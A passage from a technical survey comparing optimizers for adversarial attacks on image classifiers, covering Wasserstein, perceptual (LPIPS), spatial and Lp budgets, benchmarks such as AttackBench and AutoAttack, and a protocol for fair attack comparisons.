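Levine and Feizi describe a transport plan by its flows between neighbouring pixels. If distance counts horizontal plus vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other. An MNIST image then needs only 1,512 variables, and the budget becomes an L1 ball in the space of flows. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) run PGD in this space while keeping every pixel non-negative. Their attack was about 160 times faster than the original one, but its changes were about 1.2 times larger. They call these results first experiments and don't compare the attack with dual projection, so the faster attack may miss considerably more errors.

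Recent work, including *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), mostly places the Wasserstein ball around the whole data distribution instead of around one image. In the usual version of this threat model, the attacker has an average budget for the dataset and can divide it unevenly among images. Suppose two images need changes of 0.05 and 0.08 to cause an error, and the average budget is 0.03. A separate limit of 0.03 for each image would prevent both errors, but an attacker who can pool the budget has 0.06 to use, which is enough to cause an error on the first image.

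The 2025 attack collects candidate adversarial points for each image, then optimizes how much of the image's weight in the dataset to move to each candidate. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) looks for a single map that sends every training example to its adversarial version. Both methods divide a budget among examples, so they don't replace dual projection or the dual LMO, which move brightness within one image.

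### Good gradients with a bad constraint

The networks in the three-attack comparison were undefended, and both successful attacks used the same kind of gradients as the failed one, so gradient masking can't explain why projected Sinkhorn left 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The usual test for masking is to try a gradient-free attack. Here, one with an accurate constraint would beat the original PGD attack by a wide margin, and an evaluator might wrongly blame the network's gradients. The L1 version of PGD described in the first section, which projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box, also handles its constraint inaccurately, though to a lesser degree.

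Simple checks on the constraint can catch such failures. An evaluator can project a point that already satisfies the constraint and confirm that it does not move. The evaluator can also use a linear programming solver to compute the exact Wasserstein distance for a sample of finished adversarial examples, which shows whether any exceed the budget or leave part of it unused.

Robust accuracy should also never rise with the budget, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. Wu and colleagues' own Frank-Wolfe attack fails this check on the MNIST network trained on projected Sinkhorn, where accuracy rose from 4.8% at a budget of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Measured before the final correction for pixels brighter than 1, accuracy fell from 0.8% to 0.0% over the same budgets, so the correction was undoing successful attacks.

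## Which optimizers work for perceptual and geometric changes?

A small rotation barely changes how a photograph looks but changes nearly every pixel, so the rotated image is far from the original in Lp distance. Some attacks therefore limit a perceptual distance, which estimates how different two images look, and others move pixels instead of recolouring them. Gradient attacks work well with a perceptual limit if they handle the constraint properly. They often fail on rotations and translations, where trying several hundred combinations finds far more errors.

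### A distance measured inside a network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares how a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned it into an attack budget. They compute it as follows:

1. Run each image through a fixed network, usually the early image classifier AlexNet, and record the activations (the outputs of its units) at several layers.
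2. At every position in a layer, scale the list of channel activations to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, and join all the layers into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

If the two channels at some position have activations of 3 and 4, scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 6 and 8 give the same result, so doubling both adds nothing to the distance. Swapping the original activations to 4 and 3 adds 0.28 before the division by layer size.

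In a study with about 14,000 judgements, people saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same. Each attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

For an LPIPS budget, no formula gives the projection that PGD needs, and the allowed set isn't convex. Suppose φ had a single entry, equal to ten times the product of the changes to two pixels, and the budget was 0.05. Changes of (0.20, 0) and (0, 0.20) would both have distance zero, but their midpoint, (0.10, 0.10), would have distance 0.10, which exceeds the budget.

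### Perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian attack

Laidlaw's group built two attacks for this budget. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) keeps PGD's alternation of step and projection but approximates both. For the step, it treats φ as linear around the current image. With J as the matrix of derivatives of φ and g as the gradient of the loss, it solves

maximize gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η,

where η is the step size in LPIPS. The best δ points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, so it favours pixels that raise the loss without changing the activations much. If two pixels have the same slope of 1 but the first affects φ twice as strongly, a step with η = 0.1 is (0.022, 0.089) and raises a linear loss by 0.112. A step of the same perceptual size along the plain gradient raises it by only 0.089. PPGD never computes J in full. It runs five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of JᵀJ with vectors.

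One version of PPGD projects the image back into the ball by following the gradient of the distance with Newton's method, which usually takes two or three steps. Another halves the interval between the current image and the original ten times. Both return an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack does for its own constraint. It maximizes

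margin loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the budget. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs gradient ascent five times, multiplying λ by ten whenever a run ends outside the budget. It projects only once, at the end.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran both attacks on a classifier for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They had trained the classifier on perceptual adversarial examples, and it had 72.6% accuracy without an attack. The budget was 0.5 when AlexNet measured the distance, and 0.25 when the attacked classifier did. These are the robust accuracies:

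| Network measuring LPIPS | Projection | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Newton | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| AlexNet | Bisection | 45.2% | 4.2% |
| Attacked classifier | Newton | 49.7% | 53.8% |
| Attacked classifier | Bisection | 43.3% | 39.6% |

LPA was stronger in three of the four comparisons, and by a wide margin with AlexNet. It used more gradient steps, 200 against PPGD's 40, but each PPGD step takes more computation. With AlexNet and the bisection projection, PPGD needs 800 forward passes and LPA needs 612.

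LPA and PPGD perform more similarly when their changes are equally easy to see. At an LPIPS budget of 0.5, people called 27% of LPA's pairs different and 9% of PPGD's. With PPGD's budget doubled to 1.0, people noticed 25% of its changes, and it succeeded on 91.8% of images, compared with 98.4% for LPA at 0.5. LPA's large lead at a fixed LPIPS budget therefore comes partly from changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates.

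LPA also reduced an L2-trained classifier to 0.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack with an L2 budget left it at 41.0%. The two attacks searched different sets of images, so this gap reflects a difference between threat models.

### PWCF, a general constrained solver

Laidlaw's attacks were designed for one distance. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) instead adapted PyGRANSO, a general solver that accepts any loss and constraints that are differentiable almost everywhere. They call their method PWCF (PyGRANSO with constraint folding).

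PyGRANSO minimizes μf + v, where f is the negative loss, v is the total constraint violation, and μ is a weight. Each iteration has four parts:

1. **Direction.** The solver treats the loss and the constraints as linear and adds a curvature estimate from BFGS, the quasi-Newton method. This gives a quadratic program, whose solution is the search direction. Solving a series of such programs is called sequential quadratic programming.
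2. **Steering.** If the direction would reduce the violation too little, the solver lowers μ until the direction achieves a fixed share of the reduction possible when ignoring the loss.
3. **Line search.** The solver tries different step lengths until one improves μf + v enough.
4. **Stopping test.** The solver looks for a weighted combination of recent gradients that nearly cancels out. It stops if it finds one and the violation is also small.

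The stopping test uses several gradients because a single gradient may not shrink as the search approaches a minimum at a kink. For example, the slope of |u| is −1 to the left of its minimum and +1 to the right, however close the search gets, but the two slopes average to zero. With the usual tolerance of 0.01, a result can exceed an L2 budget of 0.5 by 2%, so an evaluator should scale it back into the ball before counting it as a success.

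PyGRANSO was slow on images when used directly, partly because every pixel value has its own limits. Constraint folding combines these limits into one constraint by taking the Euclidean length of all the violations. With limits of 0 and 1, for example, pixel values of 1.03, −0.04 and 0.50 have violations of 0.03, 0.04 and 0, which fold into a single violation of 0.05. Because the gradient of the L∞ distance involves only the pixel with the largest change, PWCF replaces the L∞ budget with a separate limit on each pixel value and folds those limits too.

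PWCF also caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive value already means the input is misclassified. Without a cap, the solver can keep raising the loss while making little progress on the constraints.

### New errors under Lp budgets

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, compared PWCF with APGD on adversarially trained models. Each attack ran with both cross-entropy and the margin loss, and the last column counts an image as robust only if it survived all four runs:

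| Dataset and budget | APGD | PWCF | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1, 12 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 0.03 | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2, 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L∞, 0.016 | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

Outside the L1 test, PWCF found errors that APGD had missed on 0.07% to 0.40% of images. It was about ten times slower, so APGD with ten times as many restarts might have found some of them too. PWCF also depends heavily on the loss function. With cross-entropy alone, it lowered the CIFAR-10 L∞ model's accuracy only from 90.81% to 88.71%. Liang and colleagues think this is because the gradient of cross-entropy grows as the attack progresses and outweighs the constraints.

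PWCF can also search for the smallest change that causes an error. Its average change on CIFAR-10 was 12.02 under L1, compared with 13.92 for FAB, and the two were nearly equal under L2 and L∞. PWCF was usually faster in these tests.

PWCF's main attraction is that it accepts unusual distances. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes work that used L1.5 as a compromise between sparse and smooth changes. For L1.5 and L8, Liang and colleagues had no other attack to compare with, so they tested PWCF against itself on 60 images. They searched for the smallest successful change to each image, then ran an attack with a fixed budget of 1.2 times that size. Every image therefore had a known successful change within the budget, but PWCF failed to find one for 13% of images under L1.5 and 1% under L8.

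Frank-Wolfe would have been a natural baseline here. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, its linear step has a closed form for every Lp distance with p above 1. For L1.5, for example, each pixel changes in proportion to the square of its derivative.

### A perceptual test with known errors

Liang and colleagues also used PWCF to look for the smallest successful LPIPS change on 85 ImageNet-100 images. For every image, it was well below the budget of 0.5 that Laidlaw's group had used. A perfect attack should therefore succeed on all 85 at that budget, and probably on nearly all the others. These are the results for the whole validation set with the margin loss:

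| Attack | Results outside the budget | Successes within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0.0% | 100% |

(Fast-LPA is a version of LPA for adversarial training, without the final projection.)

PWCF found the 3% of errors that LPA missed. With cross-entropy, PWCF led by more, 93.6% to 80.5%, although 0.62% of its results exceeded the budget. The result for PPGD looks too low. On what appears to be the same model, Laidlaw's group reported 31.1% accuracy under PPGD, or errors on about 69% of images. Their figure for LPA, 98.4%, is close to the table's. The choice of projection might explain the PPGD discrepancy, since it changed accuracy under PPGD by 16.5 points in the earlier experiment.

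Recent work also uses perceptual distances to score attacks instead of limiting them. *DASH* (2025), a framework that builds on existing attacks, reports three such scores: LPIPS, the structural similarity index SSIM, and FID, which compares whole collections of images. These scores can rank attacks differently. Among the three black-box attacks in one of its CIFAR-10 tests, Sign Flip had the best LPIPS but the worst SSIM and FID. The best optimizer under one perceptual budget may therefore not be the best under another.

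### Rotations and translations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction. The search has three variables, an angle and two shifts. The transformed image is differentiable with respect to all three, so PGD can search them directly, and its projection only clips each variable to its range.

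Engstrom and colleagues compared 200 steps of PGD with a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all. They also tried the worst of ten random transformations. These are the accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | One random change | PGD | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
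| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, grid search found errors on at least 59% of the test images where PGD had failed. Extra computation can't explain this, because trying ten random transformations also beat PGD on every model. On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, PGD did about as well as a single random transformation, so following the gradient barely helped.

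Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss over rotations and shifts and found many separate peaks, most of them low, and large flat areas on MNIST. The angles that fool a classifier often form several separate ranges, and PGD climbs whichever peak is nearest. The gradient also carries little information about a shift of three pixels, or of 24 on ImageNet. This is because the attack blends neighbouring pixels to shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, so the gradient depends only on differences between neighbours.

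PGD had only one random start per image, so more starts would have helped. But with three variables, a grid is simple and takes only 775 forward passes. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most errors, and that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more.

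A grid can still miss errors between its points. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests vision transformers with every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, and with half-pixel shifts of up to three. Models designed to be unaffected by whole-pixel shifts kept their accuracy on the whole-pixel grid but lost some on the half-pixel grid, so testing only whole-pixel shifts would have made them seem completely robust to translation.

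### Moving each pixel separately

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes stAdv, an attack that gives every pixel its own displacement. It chooses two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is too many for a grid search. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a displaced position in the original. If that position lies 0.3 of the way from a pixel of 0.20 to one of 0.80, the new value is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.38.

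The attack uses L-BFGS with a line search to minimize a version of the margin loss for a chosen wrong class, plus 0.05 times a smoothness penalty that sums the differences between neighbouring displacements. Moving a pixel within a uniform area doesn't change the image, so the gradient is largest at edges, and Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements there.

StAdv succeeded on 99.56% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet. On a version trained with L∞ PGD examples, it succeeded on 49.19%, compared with 21.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack under an L∞ limit. L∞ training therefore protects poorly against pixel displacement, but the comparison doesn't show that L-BFGS is a better optimizer, because the attacks searched different sets and stAdv had no fixed limit on displacement. Its smoothness penalty doesn't impose one, since shifting the whole image by ten pixels incurs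 no penalty.

People shown pairs of images picked the stAdv image as the more realistic one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, those images were made to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and fooling a robust one may require more visible distortion.

Later displacement attacks use other optimizers. *SSTA* (2023) uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, and *STBA* (2024) estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Running L-BFGS, AdamW and PGD on the same displacements under the same limit would show whether the choice of optimizer matters.

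### Dimension, projection and smoothness

Whether exhaustive search is feasible depends on the number of parameters. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces rotation and translation with a general six-parameter affine transformation, which can also scale and shear the image. Trying five values for each parameter would give 15,625 combinations, which is still feasible for a small test set, but 31 values would give 888 million. Random sampling followed by gradient steps from the best samples is a reasonable compromise for search spaces of this size.

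With thousands of variables, an attack needs gradients or a very large number of queries, and the time spent on projection starts to matter. PGD is hard to beat when projection is fast and exact, as it is for the common Lp budgets. If projection has no formula, as with LPIPS, a penalty or a general solver avoids projecting at every step. Projection is also difficult for a Wasserstein budget, but the budget is convex, so a specialised routine can project accurately.

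Easy projection doesn't help if the loss has many separate peaks. PGD can fail on rotations even though it can project them exactly, while LPA does well with LPIPS despite a much more complicated constraint. Kinks are less of an obstacle than separate peaks. A solver such as PyGRANSO can combine gradients from both sides of a kink, but no local method can detect a higher peak elsewhere.

If an attacker may both rotate an image and change its pixels, the search can use a different method for each type of change. Engstrom and colleagues combined a grid search over rotations and translations with PGD over L∞ changes, and found that together they reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the reductions from each alone.

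## How much does the optimizer matter next to loss, step size and code?

On many models, changing the loss affects an attack's results more than changing the optimizer does, and switching to a different implementation of the same attack can affect them even more. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, so a gain that seems to come from a new optimizer may come from a better loss or a badly configured baseline.

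### How AttackBench compares attacks

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks with their default settings on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. After 2,000 forward and backward passes on an image, their software gives the attack a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack cannot make further progress. The software also keeps the smallest successful change found, because some implementations return their last point instead of their best.

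The benchmark runs a fixed-budget attack such as APGD at ten values of ε to find the smallest change with which the attack succeeds. The benchmark doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower bound, then bisects. Each run gets about 200 passes, enough for 100 ordinary steps.

The benchmark then scores each attack against the best result that any attack found for each image. Let a be the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ the smallest budget at which this combined result breaks every image. The score, called optimality, is

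(aε₀ − A) / (aε₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined result. Each area equals the average smallest change found, with changes above ε₀ counted as ε₀.

Suppose the smallest known changes for four images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and one attack finds 0.1, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. Then A* is 0.25 and A is 0.275, so the attack scores 0.125/0.15, or 83%. If a fifth image needs a change of 4.0 under every attack, ε₀ rises to 4.0 and the score rises to 98.7%, although the attack is no better on the first four images. A few hard images can therefore make all attacks look nearly optimal. The score also doesn't measure how many errors an attack misses at a standard budget such as 8/255.

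### The leading attacks

These are the two best attacks for each distance on CIFAR-10, with their scores averaged over the five models:

| Distance | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | L1-APGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | APGD with target classes, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

No attack reached 100%, so each one missed, at least once, a smaller change that another attack found. Under L∞, the older Basic Iterative Method scored 94.6%, only three points below APGD. The ImageNet results were similar, except under L1, where APGD beat PDPGD by 98.0% to 97.3% but took three times as long.

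Nearly all the leading attacks normalize or project the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't determine the step length. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Only some, including APGD, use Adam or momentum. The attacks also differ in other ways, and Cinà and colleagues did not test each feature separately. Their team includes developers of DDN, FMN and σ-zero.

Three of the leaders are minimum-distance attacks that earlier sections did not cover. DDN (decoupling direction and norm, 2019) minimizes L2 distance. It takes a step along the normalized gradient, then rescales the total change to a chosen length. If the image fools the model, DDN reduces that length by 5%. Otherwise, it increases the length by 5%. The search therefore keeps crossing the decision boundary while its steps get smaller.

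PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent, 2021) minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the model, much like Carlini and Wagner's attack. But it adjusts the weight during the search instead of running a separate search for each weight. It also uses a separate step to shrink the change. Under L1, this step moves every entry toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, so shrinking (0.05, −0.01, 0.03) by 0.02 gives (0.03, 0, 0.01).

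σ-zero (2024) minimizes the number of changed values. That count has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over all changes δᵢ. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack also sets small entries to zero after each step, using a threshold that rises while the attack succeeds and falls while it fails.

AttackBench leaves out many of the optimizers in earlier sections, including Frank-Wolfe, conjugate-gradient, learned and region-searching attacks. It also has no gradient-free attacks, which Cinà and colleagues plan to add, and no Wasserstein or perceptual budgets. It includes the Brendel-Bethge attack, which ranks near the bottom, mostly because the tested version could not find a misclassified image to start from. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under L2, the attack averaged 634 forward passes and no backward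 passes. On a robust model where it usually found a starting point, it scored 90.7% under L∞.

### One attack in different code

Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) credit the higher score to the AdvLib library, but the results for individual models match the original code. The main difference they found is that ART runs five random starts by default and the original runs one. With five starts, the attack uses up its 2,000 passes before the search reaches small values of ε. An evaluator who tested a single ε without a cap on passes might see a much smaller gap. The benchmark also lists the original as L1-APGD and ART's version as plain APGD, so their L1 steps may differ too.

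On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. AdvLib used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy, but the loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model with an L2 budget of 3, Croce and Hein found that robust accuracy under APGD was 31.5% with cross-entropy and 30.9% with DLR. Running AdvLib's version with cross-entropy would separate the effect of the loss from that of the code.

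Some implementations hardly ran. On one adversarially trained model under L∞, the TorchAttacks library's APGD averaged one forward pass and no backward passes, and had a success rate of 10.1%. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, it performed about as well as the original implementation. The first run should have scored close to zero under the benchmark's formula, but the benchmark lists it at 61.7%, so scores for implementations with low success rates look unreliable. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so this problem shouldn't affect them.

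### Three losses and two optimizers

Croce and Hein's test of PGD and APGD on 43 models, introduced in the first section, allows a more direct comparison of loss and optimizer. These are the average robust accuracies with all three losses that they tried, using 100 iterations, five restarts and the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best:

| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
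|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowers average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowers it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. These averages include several defenses on which cross-entropy fails badly, so the difference is smaller on a typical adversarially trained model. On six models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

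Step size matters too. On some defenses, PGD with a fixed step of 2ε, which is usually far too long, worked better than APGD. Croce and Hein liken PGD with steps this long to an informed random search, which can help when the gradient is misleading.

### Which parts of AutoAttack exposed weak defenses

Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points on 13 and more than 30 points on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts.

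These four models show how differently the parts of AutoAttack can perform:

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
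| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, the Madry group's model | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Targeted APGD on the DLR loss was the strongest of the four attacks. On its own, it gave a lower figure than the original publication for 45 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others fell at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

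Against the model with bilateral adversarial training, APGD left 69.62% accuracy with cross-entropy, 36.58% with the untargeted DLR loss and 29.73% with nine target classes. Adding the other three attacks lowered accuracy only to 26.93%. The first three results all used APGD as the optimizer, so the loss and the targets explain nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

The k-winners-take-all model is an exception. This defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the model's output jump as the input changes. Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points more than the best gradient attack did. FAB found no errors on this model. In AttackBench, it scored below 1% on such a model under L∞, compared with 98% on an ordinary robust model.

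Cross-entropy did best on classifiers with random components, where Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 evaluations. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the model misclassifies the input, so random variation is less likely to reverse the error.

Some recent evaluations still use a narrow set of attacks. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) cite these AutoAttack results but test their defense with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

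### Repairing a vanishing loss

Large logits can reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to zero, as the first section described. Suppose the logits are 120 for the correct class and 10 and 0 for the other two. In the single-precision arithmetic that most models use, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, so the loss and its gradient are zero too. Dividing the logits by 40 gives 3, 0.25 and 0. This leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the loss to 0.11, with a usable gradient.

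Lee and Chandrakasan found this failure in ordinary networks as well as in special defenses. It was worse without weight decay, since large weights produce large logits. They also found that aiming the attack at the second most likely class generally worked better than rescaling. In the example, the cross-entropy for that class is 110. Its gradient raises that class's logit and lowers the correct one equally, as the margin loss does.

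On one CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 4/255, this repair lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%, and under single-step FGSM from 28.66% to 9.93%. Plain PGD had as many total random starts as the repaired version, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. A new optimizer that used the margin loss could have shown a similar lead over PGD on this network without searching any better.

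### SDM, a sequence of losses

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) takes ordinary PGD steps but changes the loss as it goes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed it to avoid points where cross-entropy is high but the model still classifies the image correctly. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 images where Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, although PGD's points had a higher cross-entropy on average. SDM failed on only 20 of those images.

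SDM's first stage minimizes p_y, the probability of the correct class. Until the model errs, later stages maximize

(p_w − p_y) / (p_w − pₙ),

where p_w is the highest probability of any wrong class and pₙ is the nth highest probability overall. (A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero.) In stage 2, p_w and pₙ are the same number, so the attack just maximizes p_w − p_y. Stage 3 also pushes down the next competitor. With probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class, 0.35 for the leading wrong class and 0.15 for the next, the stage-3 loss is −0.25. If the 0.15 falls to 0.05 and the first two don't change, the loss rises to −0.17. A 100-step attack runs five stages of ten steps, then repeats them.

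On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images and APGD on 57.28%. SDM found nearly all the errors that APGD found, plus errors on another 1.51% of the images. SDM's lead over APGD averaged 4.23 points across four defenses, but the 2026 comparison doesn't state which loss APGD used.

An earlier version, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compares SDM with APGD under each loss separately. SDM's average lead was 2.80 points over APGD with cross-entropy and 1.57 points over APGD with DLR. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, the error rate was 49.61% under APGD with cross-entropy, 52.86% under APGD with DLR and 53.30% under SDM. On that model, changing APGD's loss was therefore enough to gain 3.25 points of SDM's 3.69-point lead over APGD with cross-entropy.

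SDM's success rate was 0.25 points below AutoAttack's on average, but it used only 15% to 20% of the computation. It is less useful at large perturbation budgets, since APGD was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upward. Liu and colleagues tuned the number of stages and steps on two of the defenses in their main comparison, which may have helped SDM.

### A protocol for comparing optimizers

A fair claim that one optimizer beats another needs a test that changes only the optimizer. Such a test could work as follows:

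1. **Allow the same changes.** Give both attacks the same budget and pixel limits, and check every final image. Measure whether each attack can use the full budget, since the weak L1 version of PGD in the Frank-Wolfe comparison hardly could.
2. **Cross optimizers with losses.** Run both with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, using the same target classes and starting points. Report every combination, as in the table of three losses above.
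3. **Count all computation.** Include restarts, line searches and internal tuning in the number of forward and backward passes. Compare the attacks at several totals, and keep the best point that each one finds.
4. **Tune both equally.** Give each attack the same number of trials for its step size and schedule, on models that are not part of the final test. Include APGD among the baselines.
5. **Check the code.** Reproduce a published result for the baseline first, preferably with two implementations. Look at the number of backward passes to confirm that the attack actually ran.
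6. **Separate the kinds of model.** Report ordinary adversarially trained models separately from those with masked gradients, where a large gain can dominate the average.
7. **Compare image by image.** Count the images on which only the new attack succeeds and those on which only the old one does. On 10,000 images, a gain of 0.10 points could mean ten new errors and none lost, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tests if the attacks were equally good. It could also mean 510 new errors and 500 lost, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large.
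8. **Run the old attack twice.** Any second run can find new errors, even with the same optimizer. Compare the errors that the new attack adds to one baseline run with those that a second baseline run adds, using different random starts and the same computation.
9. **Remove the new part.** Switch off only the component that is supposed to explain the gain, as in the test with β = 0 suggested for ACG, and check whether the gain disappears.
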